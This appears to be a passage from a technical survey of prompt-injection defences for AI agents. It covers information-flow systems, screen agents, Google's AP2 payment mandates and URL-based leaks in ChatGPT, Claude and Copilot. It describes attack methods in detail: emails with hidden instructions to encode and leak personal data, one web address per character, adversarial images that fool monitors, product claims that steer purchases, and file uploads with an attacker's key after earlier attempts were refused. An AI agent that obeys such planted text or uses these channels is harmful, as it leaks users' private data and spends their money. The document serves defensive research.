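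No rule based only on the label "untrusted file" can separate the two. Let *f* be the contents of the file and *r*(*f*) the account the agent pays. To do the honest task, the agent must pay the account named in *f*, so bills with different account numbers must lead to different payments. A rule that untrusted data may not influence the recipient requires

*r*(*f*) = *r*(*f*′) for all *f* and *f*′.

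No agent can satisfy both requirements. Without endorsement, Randori therefore has to refuse the genuine bill too, as NOMOS did.

The experiments support this point about utility. Three of the 16 tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it. Without endorsement, Qwen's completed runs fell from 36 to 30 and MiMo's from 31 to 26. Garby and colleagues also say that removing endorsement blocks the attack, but they report results without endorsement only for Qwen and MiMo, which had resisted the attack even with it. The payment rule itself is better evidence, because it would refuse the untrusted account number whatever the model did.

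More detailed labels could help. Costa and colleagues describe labels that list everyone who could have written a piece of data. A bank agent could then endorse a bill only if nobody except the supplier could have changed it. This would stop an attacker who replaced the file on the user's computer, but not one who had taken over the supplier's email account.

Another remedy is to ask the user to confirm, which *Language-Based Agent Control* suggests for tasks that no secure policy would allow. A user who sees the payee and the amount may spot a strange name. But they may have delegated the bill because they didn't want to read it, and most people can learn little from an account number alone.

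### Do four systems share the same limit?

Garby and colleagues regard the file payment as a limit of information-flow defences in general, because four independent systems (Randori, CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT) "converge on the same residue". *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, in which the agent writes Scala code. The compiler checks which powers the code uses before it runs, and protected data stays wrapped so that the model never sees it as plain text.

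Their own account of the successful attacks includes two different cases. One is the file payment, which succeeded against Randori and CaMeL. The other comes from AgentDojo's travel agency, where the attacker wants the agent to recommend a certain hotel. This attack counts as successful if the agent's answer contains particular text, so an agent that quotes the hotel's reviews word for word, including the attacker's sentence, counts as compromised even if it has only done what the user asked.

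| System | File payment succeeded | Hotel text counted as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | Yes, in 2 runs | Not tested |
| CaMeL | Yes | Yes |
| TACIT | No | Yes, its only failure |
| FIDES, rules on | No | No |

FIDES fits the claim least well. Costa and colleagues do describe the hotel attack as outside their rules' scope, since it alters text without changing the agent's actions. But with the rules on, AgentDojo counted only three successful attacks against FIDES, all in the workplace chat, and Costa and colleagues found that none was a real injection. In one case, AgentDojo counts an attempt to invite someone to the chat as a success even when FIDES blocks it. In other cases, the agent posts a message that the rules deliberately allow because everyone in the channel may already read its contents.

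FIDES might still fail against a forged bill. Its rule for payments checks whether the planner chose the tool based on trusted data, but not where the arguments came from. The planner could store the bill in a variable, use the quarantined model to extract the account number, and pass that number to the payment tool without reading it. The rule would permit the payment even if the number belonged to an attacker. The lack of successful banking attacks is therefore not evidence that FIDES can distinguish a forged bill from a real one.

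In the hotel case, the user may book a worse hotel if the agent presents the attacker's sentence as its own advice. This is a different problem from a payment to a thief, and how much it matters depends on whether the user can tell that the sentence came from a review.

Only two of the four systems have the file payment in common. Some overlap is likely because all four were tested on AgentDojo, with many of the same tasks and the same scoring code. Garby and colleagues are still right that, for this payment, doing the task conflicts with keeping untrusted data away from the recipient. That conflict would arise in any of these systems, regardless of how many failed the test.

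### Branch steering on a screen

Agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the mouse and typing make decisions like the hotel booking at almost every step. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents, which is difficult because the planner is not allowed to see the screen it must control.

The planner writes a program with instructions for every situation it can foresee. Before an important click, the program has a quarantined vision model describe the screen. A quarantined language model compares the description with a prediction, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and returns yes or no. The interpreter uses the answer to choose one of the branches already in the program.

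| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL adapted to screens |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 40 |

About half of the steps in the screen plans are fallbacks that go unused in a given run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models without these restrictions. With small open models, performance improved by up to 19%, so writing a plan in advance can help a weak model.

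Each branch is also a possible target for an attacker. An attacker who controls part of a web page, such as an advertisement, can't add a step to the plan but can change the quarantined model's output. The interpreter may then take a valid branch that the user wouldn't have wanted, or click in the wrong place. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

Rules about tool calls are hard to apply to clicks. A monitor can check the recipient of a payment, but a click has only a position on the screen. The same click might log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is displayed. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out CaMeL's data-flow rules and tested two checks that look for a second source of evidence about the screen.

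One defense compares the screenshot with the page's code. A browser stores a web page as a tree of elements called the DOM, so if the vision model reports a cookie banner, software can look for a matching element there. To defeat this check, Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, with a link to the attacker's website. When the plan looked for a cookie banner, the agent could find and click the fake one. The DOM provided no independent evidence because the attacker had also written that part of it.

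Checking where the link leads isn't enough, because it can go to a harmless site first and reach the attacker's site in a later step. Nearly every browsing plan deals with cookie banners early on. Foerster and colleagues had put this routine into the planner's standing instructions to make plans more reliable, which also makes them easier to predict. An attacker can even put the fake banner on a page that the agent is likely to visit later.

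A second, independent vision model can check the first model's answer against the screenshot and the original instruction. This can help because an image altered to fool one model often fails to fool another. Foerster and colleagues altered the pixels of an advertisement using the first model's gradients, which show how small changes to an image affect the model's output. The altered image made the model return a position and a plausible explanation that matched the element the plan specified. The wrong answer then seemed consistent with both the screenshot and the DOM, so the second model could accept it.

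These attacks assume a strong attacker who knows the user's task and the agent's tools and can roughly predict the plan. They show that both checks can fail, but not how often an ordinary malicious advertisement would defeat them. Foerster and colleagues expect any data-flow defence for such agents to be probabilistic, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check. For agents that work only in a browser, software can instead filter the requests that a click sends to websites, even if the model misidentified what it was clicking. Desktop programs have no common layer where a monitor could do the same.

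## Payment mandates that sign the purchase but not the choice

A purchase, unlike a click on a screen, has a few fields that software can check, such as the seller, the item and the price. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses these fields to make purchases by agents verifiable through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. Google announced the protocol in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, has since taken over its standardisation, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

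### From a request to a payment

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, defines five roles. The shopping agent finds products and carries out the purchase. The merchant sells the goods, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods. The trusted surface is a screen on which the user reads and approves mandates. It must run on ordinary code, not a language model, so that injected text can't change what the user sees. One company may fill several roles.

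When the user is present, a purchase has seven steps:

1. The user tells the shopping agent what they want, and the agent fills a basket at the merchant.
2. The merchant signs a checkout that lists the goods and the price.
3. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods are available and picks one.
4. The agent drafts one mandate for the goods and one for the payment. The user approves both on the trusted surface.
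5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant compares the other mandate with the checkout it signed, and the payment processor collects the money.
7. The merchant and the processor return receipts.

A user can also leave the agent to buy something later, for instance when the price drops. The user approves open mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished basket. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs closed mandates with its own key. The open mandates identify that key, so the merchant and the credential provider can verify that the user authorised this agent and check that the purchase is within the limits.

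| Version | Mandate | Main contents | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Intent | The agent's restatement of the request, product criteria, allowed payment methods, expiry time | User |
| 0.1 | Cart | Exact goods, price, delivery address, payee | Merchant, then user |
| 0.1 | Payment | Amount, payment token, whether the user was present | User |
| 0.2 | Open checkout | Limits on what the agent may buy | User |
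| 0.2 | Closed checkout | Fingerprint of the merchant's checkout | User, or agent if the user is absent |
| 0.2 | Open payment | Budget and allowed payment methods | User |
| 0.2 | Closed payment | Amount and the same fingerprint | User, or agent if the user is absent |

In version 0.2, a company that provides agents may also sign for the user, if the companies checking the mandate trust it.

Version 0.1 mainly covered purchases with the user present. Its intent mandate contained the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language, which a merchant had to interpret. As Aviv, Gandh and colleagues explain in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), version 0.2 added the full procedure for absent users and defences against replay, the reuse of an old mandate. It also turned the user's conditions into limits that software can check.

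### Frauds the signatures prevent

The two closed mandates contain the same fingerprint of the merchant's signed checkout:

checkout hash = transaction ID = *H*(signed checkout)

where *H* is a standard hash function. If someone raises the price or changes the delivery address after the user approves, the fingerprints no longer match and the merchant has to reject the purchase. A thief who copies a payment mandate can't use it for a different basket. An agent that exceeds the user's limits can still sign a closed mandate, but the merchant or the credential provider will refuse it.

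The signatures also serve as evidence in disputes. If a customer orders shoes and later denies it, the merchant can produce the mandate the customer signed. The same evidence can count against a user whose agent made a mistake. AP2 version 0.1 gives the example of an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red ones. If the user approved the basket, the key evidence is the user's signature on a mandate for blue shoes. Payment networks set their own rules on who bears the loss, but a valid signature probably makes it harder for the user to get a refund for the wrong shoes.

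### A valid mandate for a worse drill

Suppose a user wants an 18-volt cordless drill with two batteries for at most €150, and leaves the agent to buy one from a particular online shop. The shop sells two that qualify. One costs €89, and the other costs €139 and has a shorter warranty and no advantages. The supplier of the more expensive drill writes its product description and falsely claims in it that the cheaper drill has been withdrawn and replaced by this one. The agent believes the claim, ranks the more expensive drill first and buys it.

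| Check | Who makes it | Why the €139 drill passes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the checkout match the one the shop signed? | Shop | The shop really does sell the drill at this price |
| Do the mandates belong to this checkout? | Shop and payment processor | Both contain its fingerprint |
| Did the user authorise this agent? | Shop and credential provider | The user signed open mandates that name the agent's key |
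| Is the item within the limits? | Shop | It is an 18-volt drill with two batteries |
| Are the price and payee within the limits? | Credential provider | €139 is below €150, and the user chose this shop |

Every check gives the right answer. Write *C* for the set of all purchases within the user's limits and *c* for the one the agent makes. The shop and the credential provider check whether

*c* ∈ *C*

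but the user wanted the best purchase in *C*. Both drills are in the set, so an attacker who only influences the choice between them never triggers a refusal.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) points out that AP2's designers accept that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and rely on limits in the mandates to cap the damage. In the drill example, the user overpays by €50, and the limit would have capped the loss at €150 even if the drill had been useless. A limit of €90 would have prevented the attack, but the user sets the limit before knowing the prices. If the cheapest suitable drill had cost €95, the agent would have bought nothing.

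If the user had been present, the trusted surface would have shown the more expensive drill at its correct price. A user who doesn't know about the €89 drill has little reason to object to one that fits the request and the budget.

### How product text changes a ranking

Louck and colleagues say that Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) were the first to publish tests of this kind of attack on AP2, in *Whispers of Wealth*. Debi's team built a shopping system with four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for basketball shoes for outdoor use. They hid an instruction in one product's description telling the system to rank that product first. The system did so in all 10 trials with the instruction and in none of the 10 without it. In 6 of the 10 attacked trials, the ranking clearly contradicted what the user had asked for, such as a particular brand.

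In a second attack, a malicious user typed instructions meant to make the agent reveal other customers' data. This succeeded in 2 of 10 trials, and in another 3 the agent tried to get some of the data. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 6% to 51%. The ranking result is much clearer, but it comes from one request and one model. It also measures which product the agent ranked first, and a user would still have had to approve the purchase.

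Louck and colleagues tested Google's reference code for version 0.2 with invented customers and three kinds of attack, all placed in a merchant's product text. The first is an instruction to look up another customer's payment methods. The second is an instruction to alter the basket, for example by adding an item or changing the payee. The third contains no instruction, only a claim about the products, like the one about the drill.

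| Attack | Model | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| Alter the basket | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Steer the choice with a claim | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

Louck and colleagues improved the wording over three rounds, and the first two figures come from the last round. In the first round the rates were 32% and 14%, so the table is a better guide to a persistent attacker than to a merchant's first attempt. The third figure comes from a newer model, and on the older one the claim worked in only 23.3% of trials.

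They then tried the claim on other models. Success here means that the agent recommended the dearer product.

| Model | Recommended the dearer product |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

Larger models were not generally safer. All seventeen Google models had rates between 23.3% and 73.3%, and the Pro models were near the top of that range. Claude Opus 5 often asked the merchant whether the cheaper product was available, or suggested a third option. Both responses are sensible, but asking the merchant helps only if the merchant isn't the one making the false claim.

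Models are more likely to act on a claim in data than to follow an instruction there, because developers train them to distrust commands from that source. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios, but acted on a factual claim in 9 of 32. The scenarios differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Zhi and colleagues saw the same pattern in some models when tool results reached the wrong task.

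In two agent frameworks other than AP2, the claim switched the agent to the more expensive product in 59 of 60 trials, compared with none of 60 without it. Louck and colleagues also tested Google's consumer assistant, which recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials when they pasted the claim into the chat, but the more expensive one in all twelve trials when it read the same claim on a web page. The filter seems to protect against text that users type, but shopping agents get product text from web pages and merchants.

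These tests measured recommendations, and Louck and colleagues did not run the third attack on Google's sample agent for purchases made while the user is absent. The drill example therefore combines a demonstrated effect on the agent's choice with the specification's rules for autonomous payment. No study has yet measured how often the whole sequence succeeds.

### When the attacker influences the limits

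The drill's supplier worked within limits the user had chosen freely, but Aviv and colleagues show how a merchant could influence those limits. In their example, a user wants one camera for no more than $50 and will be absent when the agent buys it. The merchant claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the payee will be known only at checkout. Its pricing tool returns the same range and no payee.

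The user's limit is $50, but the agent drafts an open payment mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the payee. A second agent is supposed to catch such differences from the request, but someone has loosened its instructions, so it accepts the merchant's explanation. The user sees the higher ceiling described as headroom and approves it. The merchant later charges $80 for the camera, which passes the check on the amount because it is within the signed limit.

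This failure is easier to fix than the one in the drill purchase, because the right value is in the user's request. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, say clearly when the payee is unrestricted, and reject a ceiling above the one the user gave. Ordinary software can do that last check by comparing 80 with 50. The trusted surface would need to receive the user's original limit directly, since a copy from the agent could be wrong too.

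The camera is one of five attacks that Aviv and colleagues demonstrated. The other four exploit different weaknesses:

- A competitor runs a tool with nearly the same name as a shop's pricing tool. Some requests reach it by mistake, and it uses the transaction numbers in them to call tools reserved for the credential provider.
- A merchant replays transaction numbers at a credential provider it shares with a rival, and receives payment tokens that belong to the rival's customers.
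- An attacker uses a look-alike address to move the shopping agent to version 0.1, which lacks the newer defences against replay.
- A fraudster with a stolen card writes a low risk score into an unsigned field, and falsely records that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check.

Better engineering could prevent all four, for example by matching addresses exactly, separating customers' records and signing the risk score. None of the four depends on how well an agent judges a product.

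The demonstrations come from a wider analysis, in which Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats and rated 8 of them as high risk in at least one way of deploying AP2. They averaged a standard severity score with a score for risks specific to agents, both out of 10, and multiplied the result by 0.97 because nobody had yet seen the attacks in real use. For text that misleads the agent before the user signs, this gives

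(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

and 7.0 is enough for a high rating. Eight outside experts scored a sample of the threats with the same method and arrived at the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. That is good evidence that the method gives consistent results, but not that the attacks are common. Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed, and they report no success rates.

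### Judgment integrity

Besides data flow integrity, which limits where sensitive data may go, Qu and colleagues define a property for the agent's decisions. They call it judgment integrity and require that

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

for every piece of added text *δ* that is irrelevant to the task. Here *q* is the user's request and *d* is the untrusted data the agent has to read, such as a set of product listings. The symbol ⊕ means that someone has added *δ* to this data. *J* is the decision that results, such as a ranking, a score, or a yes or no. If the added text is irrelevant, the decision should be the same with and without it.

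In the drill purchase, *q* is the request for a drill, *d* is the two honest listings, and *δ* is the claim that the cheaper drill has been withdrawn. *J*(*q*, *d*) is the €89 drill and *J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) is the €139 drill, so the agent violates judgment integrity if the claim is irrelevant.

Qu and colleagues count text as irrelevant if it doesn't change the true answer that a correct reasoner would reach. Their example is a scientific paper whose authors insert praise for their own work. The praise doesn't change the paper's contribution, so it shouldn't change the review. The claim about the drill is harder to classify because its relevance depends on whether it is true. The agent should buy the other drill if the shop has withdrawn the cheaper one, and should ignore the claim if it hasn't. A monitor that sees only the text can't tell whether the shop has withdrawn the drill.

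Even a careful human shopper who read only the same two listings might believe the claim. Qu and colleagues' definition refers to the true answer, so the shopper's decision would still be wrong. To meet that standard, an agent sometimes needs evidence from outside the listings.

Another obstacle for a monitor is that it receives *d* and *δ* as a single description, all written by the supplier. It could delete one sentence at a time and rerun the agent to see which sentences change the decision. This would find the false claim, but it would also find an honest warning that the drill comes without a charger, because good product information is supposed to influence the decision too. The agent may also rank the same products differently from one run to the next, so the monitor would need several runs for each sentence.

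Some requests have no single correct answer. Two users who ask for "a good drill" may differ on whether the brand's reputation matters. A supplier's claim that professionals prefer its drill could be relevant information or empty advertising, and the agent can't tell which from the request alone.

Researchers can still test for judgment integrity, because they write the added claim *δ* themselves and know it is false. Louck and colleagues did this by comparing agents with and without the claim. A monitor in a real purchase can't make this comparison. Qu and colleagues find that CaMeL and Progent don't enforce judgment integrity at all, since both control tool calls. Detectors that remove suspicious text offer partial protection, mainly when the text contains an instruction.

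### Binding the purchase to the listing

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which prevents the agent from naming a customer when it looks up payment methods. Instead, the credential provider identifies the customer from the login session and issues a token that works once, for one merchant and one basket. A-VIP doesn't try to judge whether product text is honest, but it stops the attack that succeeded in 90% of trials. As Louck and colleagues acknowledge, a normal access check at the credential provider would also have stopped that attack, but the token has the advantage that nobody can reuse it for another basket.

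To detect altered baskets, A-VIP records each product and price when the agent receives the listing, then compares the record with the signed basket. It rejects the basket if an item wasn't in the listing, a price or the payee has changed, or the total is wrong. Louck and colleagues also checked how much AP2's own limits would have prevented if the user's mandate had contained a list of payees and a price ceiling.

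| What the attacker achieves | AP2's payee list and price ceiling | A-VIP's comparison with the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the attacker | Rejects 634 of 634 | Rejects |
| A higher price than the listing | Rejects 534 of 534, with the ceiling at the listed price | Rejects |
| An extra item at the same total | Rejects 0 of 597 | Rejects |
| A dearer product at its listed price | Depends on the ceiling | Accepts 68 of 68 |

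AP2's existing limits would therefore stop many attacks if developers used them. Google's sample agent for purchases made while the user is absent includes both limits, but the one for when the user is present includes neither, and the software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. A-VIP mainly adds a check that catches extra items. This check depends on an accurate record of the listing, so ordinary software should make that record rather than the model, which has just read the attacker's text.

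The last row is the drill purchase. The basket contains a real product at its real price, so the comparison correctly accepts it. A-VIP then finds the cheapest product that meets the request. If the agent has chosen a more expensive one, A-VIP asks the user to confirm the purchase. All 68 successful attacks in the test triggered this question, which was inevitable because every promoted product cost more than the cheapest suitable one.

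A-VIP treats a budget as permission to spend up to that amount. In 24 honest cases where the more expensive product was the right choice, the rule therefore interrupted all 16 users who had set no budget and none of the 8 who had. In the drill purchase, the user set a limit of €150, so the rule would not flag the €139 drill. Louck and colleagues write that a budget removes needless questions without weakening the protection, but this holds only if the budget is too low for the attacker's product. If they dropped the exemption, the rule would also interrupt the other 8 honest purchases.

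Applying the rule also requires a way to tell which products meet the request. For the drill, software could compare the voltage and number of batteries listed in the shop's catalogue. But if the supplier claims that the cheaper drill is too weak for masonry, somebody has to judge that claim before the cheapest suitable product can be identified. An attacker can also get around the rule by promoting a poor product at the lowest price.

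### What a user could confirm

Confirmation works better if the user sees the choice as well as the purchase. The trusted surface could show both drills with their prices and the agent's reason for rejecting the cheaper one. A user who reads that the €89 drill is no longer available can check the shop's website.

Shopping software could sometimes check claims about stock before asking anyone. AP2 already requires the merchant to sign a checkout, and in version 0.1 the signature means that the merchant will fulfil the order. The software could request a checkout for the cheaper drill, and if the shop signs it, the supplier's claim is false. This check would work against a dishonest supplier in an honest shop, but a dishonest shop could refuse to sign. The check also wouldn't help with claims about quality.

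None of the three studies tested whether people notice a bad choice when an agent asks them to confirm it. The camera example gives some reason to doubt that they would, because the user saw the higher ceiling and accepted the merchant's explanation. A user who has left an agent to buy something may also be unavailable to answer. A question that shows both prices is probably worth the interruption for a single €139 purchase, but an agent that orders office supplies every day would ask so often that people would soon stop reading the questions.

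## Leaks through permitted links and domains

An agent can leak data just by opening a web page. The site's server receives the full address and usually records it, so anything private in the address reaches the site's owner. An agent that browses needs permission to open at least some addresses. OpenAI has repeatedly changed its rules on which addresses ChatGPT may open, partly in response to two attacks by the security firm Radware.

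### From ShadowLeak to ZombieAgent

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT browses for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Users could connect it to their Gmail accounts and ask for research on the day's emails. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions telling the agent to find an employee's name and home address in the inbox, then look the person up on a website by adding these details to the end of a web address. The attacker owned the website and could read the details in the server's records, while the user saw no sign of the attack.

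The model refused to put readable personal data in the address but complied when instructed in the email to encode the data first, supposedly for security. Radware reports that this version succeeded in every test. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of an email with the same wording and gives a success rate of 50%.

The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer could not have detected it on its own network. ChatGPT already restricted which sites it would display images from, because attackers had used image addresses the same way. Radware found no comparable restriction on the pages that Deep Research could open. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about seven weeks after Radware reported it.

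OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it had received them, even if an instruction told it to add something. Software can enforce this rule by comparing two strings, and encoding the data no longer helps the attacker.

In September 2025, Radware reported a way around the rule, *ZombieAgent*, in which the attacker's email contains 37 prebuilt web addresses, one for each letter, each digit and the space. The agent finds the secret and opens the address for each character in turn, so it opens nine addresses to leak the name "Zvika Doe". Requests may arrive out of order, so Radware also prepared separate addresses for each position, such as one for an "a" in first place and another for an "a" in second place.

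The agent never changes an address, so each request complies with the rule. The agent leaks the private data through its choice of addresses, which the rule doesn't restrict. OpenAI fixed this flaw in mid-December, and Radware published its report on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026).

### Checking whether an address is public

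*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI* reports that OpenAI's fix stopped ChatGPT from opening a link in an email unless the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had typed it into the chat. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the check. OpenAI runs a crawler, which collects public web addresses much as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. Before the agent opens a page automatically, software looks for the exact address in the crawler's records. If the address isn't there, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

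An address that the crawler found independently of any conversation is unlikely to contain data from one. The check would stop ShadowLeak because no crawler would have found the attacker's web address with this employee's details at the end. It would also stop ZombieAgent if the attacker had created the 37 addresses just for the attack.

OpenAI considered allowing only well-known websites, but many of them redirect visitors to other sites, so a request to a trusted site can end up at an attacker's server. A strict list would also produce too many warnings.

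By March 2026, OpenAI was also using the system, which it calls Safe Url, in its Atlas browser and in Deep Research. OpenAI claims only that the check prevents the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL itself, not that the pages are trustworthy or free of malicious instructions.

Even this limited claim has an exception. An attacker with an ordinary website can wait until the crawler has recorded 36 of the site's pages, then assign each one a letter or digit. All 36 addresses are public and none contains private data, but the order in which the agent opens them can spell out a name. Johann Rehberger described this trick in 2023. He notes in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on his blog Embrace The Red, that OpenAI acknowledges it in its technical paper on the check.

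Rehberger still considers the check a significant improvement, and the attacker now needs an established website. He is more worried that some of OpenAI's developers may not use the check in their products. OpenAI's earlier restriction on images, for example, was missing from its Mac and iPhone apps.

### How much a choice of links can reveal

How much an attacker can learn this way has an upper limit. Suppose the attacker sees only which of *N* permitted addresses the agent opens. One request has *N* possible outcomes, so it can distinguish at most *N* possible secrets. A series of *T* requests has *N* × *N* × … × *N* = *N*ᵀ possible outcomes. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, so the attacker learns at most

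log₂(*N*ᵀ) = *T* log₂ *N*

bits. With ZombieAgent's 37 addresses, each request conveys at most log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits. The nine requests for "Zvika Doe" convey at most 46.9 bits, enough to pick out one of about 130 trillion strings. A cleverer code can't exceed this limit, since there are only so many series of requests for the attacker to tell apart.

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so it takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits to convey. The number of requests depends on how many addresses the attacker can use:

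| Addresses | Bits per request | Requests needed for a four-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 14 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 37 | 5.2 | 3 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 1 |

A developer can lower the limit by reducing *T* or *N*, but reducing *T* has a much larger effect. Halving the number of requests halves the limit, while halving the number of addresses removes only one bit per request. A developer who permits a million addresses would have to cut the list to a thousand to halve the limit.

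Research tasks make it hard to set either limit low enough to prevent leaks. An agent that opens 30 pages from a list of 1,000 can convey up to 299 bits, enough for 57 characters from ZombieAgent's alphabet. Even if the developer allows only two requests and 37 addresses, the agent can make those requests in 1,369 different ways. An attacker who already has a company's staff list could use them to identify one of 1,000 employees. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes how a single choice among four links can reveal which of four things an agent is looking for, even if nobody has hijacked the agent.

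*N* must also include the option of opening nothing. If the agent may either open a single address or leave it alone, *N* is 2 and the attacker can learn one bit. With 37 addresses, the extra option raises the limit only from 5.21 to 5.25 bits per request. The limit doesn't cover timing, so an attacker who also learns from when requests arrive may get more.

In practice, *N* depends on how many outcomes the attacker can distinguish. If an attacker runs 37 of a million permitted pages and can't see visits to the others, they can distinguish only 38 outcomes per request. But the developer usually doesn't know how many of the pages belong to the same attacker, so for a cautious estimate they have to assume that one attacker runs them all.

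### Repeated visits and nested links

Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from requesting the same address twice in a session, either with a direct rule or by caching each page for a few minutes. This makes a small set of addresses less useful, because words such as "banana" repeat letters. "Zvika Doe" has no repeated characters, so the rule would not have protected it. For nine requests among 37 addresses, a ban on repeats lowers the maximum leak only from 46.9 to 45.4 bits.

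The rule has more effect on longer secrets, since the attacker runs out of addresses after 37 requests. Using separate addresses for each position avoids this problem, but nine positions with 37 characters each require 333 pages, all of which the crawler must have recorded. Losing the order of the requests would limit the attacker more. If the attacker's server revealed only which nine of the 37 addresses the agent had opened, the attacker would learn at most 26.9 bits, though separate addresses for each position solve this problem too.

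When Anthropic released Claude's web fetch tool in September 2025, Willison explained that Claude could open only addresses that the user had supplied or that had appeared in earlier search results or fetched pages. It could not construct an address itself.

In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul exploited Claude's permission to follow links in fetched pages. Paul built a website whose first page had a link for each letter. Each link led to another page of letters, so Claude could spell out a word by clicking through the site. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way. The later addresses came from Paul's server, which could create each page when Claude requested it, and not from the user or Claude.

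The order of the requests doesn't matter, because each page's address can contain all the letters so far. A full set of pages for nine characters, with 37 links on each page, would have about 130 trillion pages at the last level alone. No crawler could record them all, so OpenAI's check would probably have stopped this version of the attack. Anthropic fixed the problem by preventing the tool from following links in fetched pages, and told Paul it had already discovered the problem internally.

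The fix also prevents Claude from using the tool to follow a harmless link from one article to another. Claude has to find the second article through a search or get the address from the user. Search results can still leak information through which page Claude opens. If an attacker ran all ten pages in a list of results, Claude's choice could convey up to 3.3 bits.

### Safeguards that stop after the first request

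A limit on web requests works only if it applies to every request. Microsoft's consumer version of Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from a web address before Copilot opened it, but the security firm Varonis found that it applied only to the first request. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a test in which Copilot was told to open the same address twice. The address contained a secret phrase, which was missing from the first request but intact in the second. An attacker could therefore get around the safeguard by telling Copilot to do everything twice.

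The attack began when a user clicked a genuine Microsoft link containing a prompt, which Copilot processed as if the user had typed it. Copilot then contacted the attacker's server, which replied with the next instruction. The attacker could ask for the user's location, for example, and use the answer to decide what to ask next. The exchange continued even if the user closed the chat. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed what the attacker would take, because most of the instructions arrived later.

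Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the safeguard to the first request to keep Copilot fast, and recommends that safeguards cover repeated and follow-up requests. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published its findings in January 2026. The Hacker News reported that Reprompt did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. But in June, Varonis announced that it had found a similar attack, SearchLeak, on Copilot's search service for businesses.

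A limit that resets with each chat has a similar weakness if the agent has a memory. In another version of ZombieAgent, the user shares a malicious file, and ChatGPT stores two instructions from it: to read a certain email from the attacker whenever the user writes, and to save any sensitive information the user shares. ChatGPT then leaks data in every later chat before it answers the user. If each chat has a limit of 50 bits, 20 chats can leak 1,000 bits.

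OpenAI tried to separate memory from connected services such as Gmail. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service, it could not use its memory in the same chat. It also would not open an attacker's web address stored in memory. Radware got around both rules by having ChatGPT read its memory first and then open the mailbox, where it found the attacker's addresses. To enforce the separation, the monitor would have had to block the use of memory and a connected service in the same chat, whichever came first.

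### Whole files sent to a permitted domain

Many agents have a list of permitted domains rather than exact addresses. A domain is the part of a web address that names the site, and permitting a domain usually permits every page and service there. When Anthropic gave Claude's code execution feature internet access in 2025, the default setting allowed connections only to a short list of domains, mostly services that distribute software packages. The list also included Anthropic's own domain for developers.

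Rehberger showed in October 2025 how an attacker could use that domain to steal files. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, a user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions. Claude copies the user's most recent conversation into a file, then runs code that uploads the file to Anthropic. The code logs in with the attacker's API key, a password-like string that identifies the customer making the request, so the file ends up in the attacker's Anthropic account.

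An upload can contain up to 30 MB, and the agent can send several files. At 5.2 bits per link, an agent would have to open about 46 million links to convey as much data as one 30 MB file. Claude refused several early versions of the attack as suspicious, but Rehberger eventually found one that worked.

Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour because it considered the problem a model safety issue, which its security reporting programme didn't cover. On 30 October, it confirmed that such leaks were within the programme's scope and blamed the closure on a mistake in its process. Anthropic's documentation already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending data to third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected.

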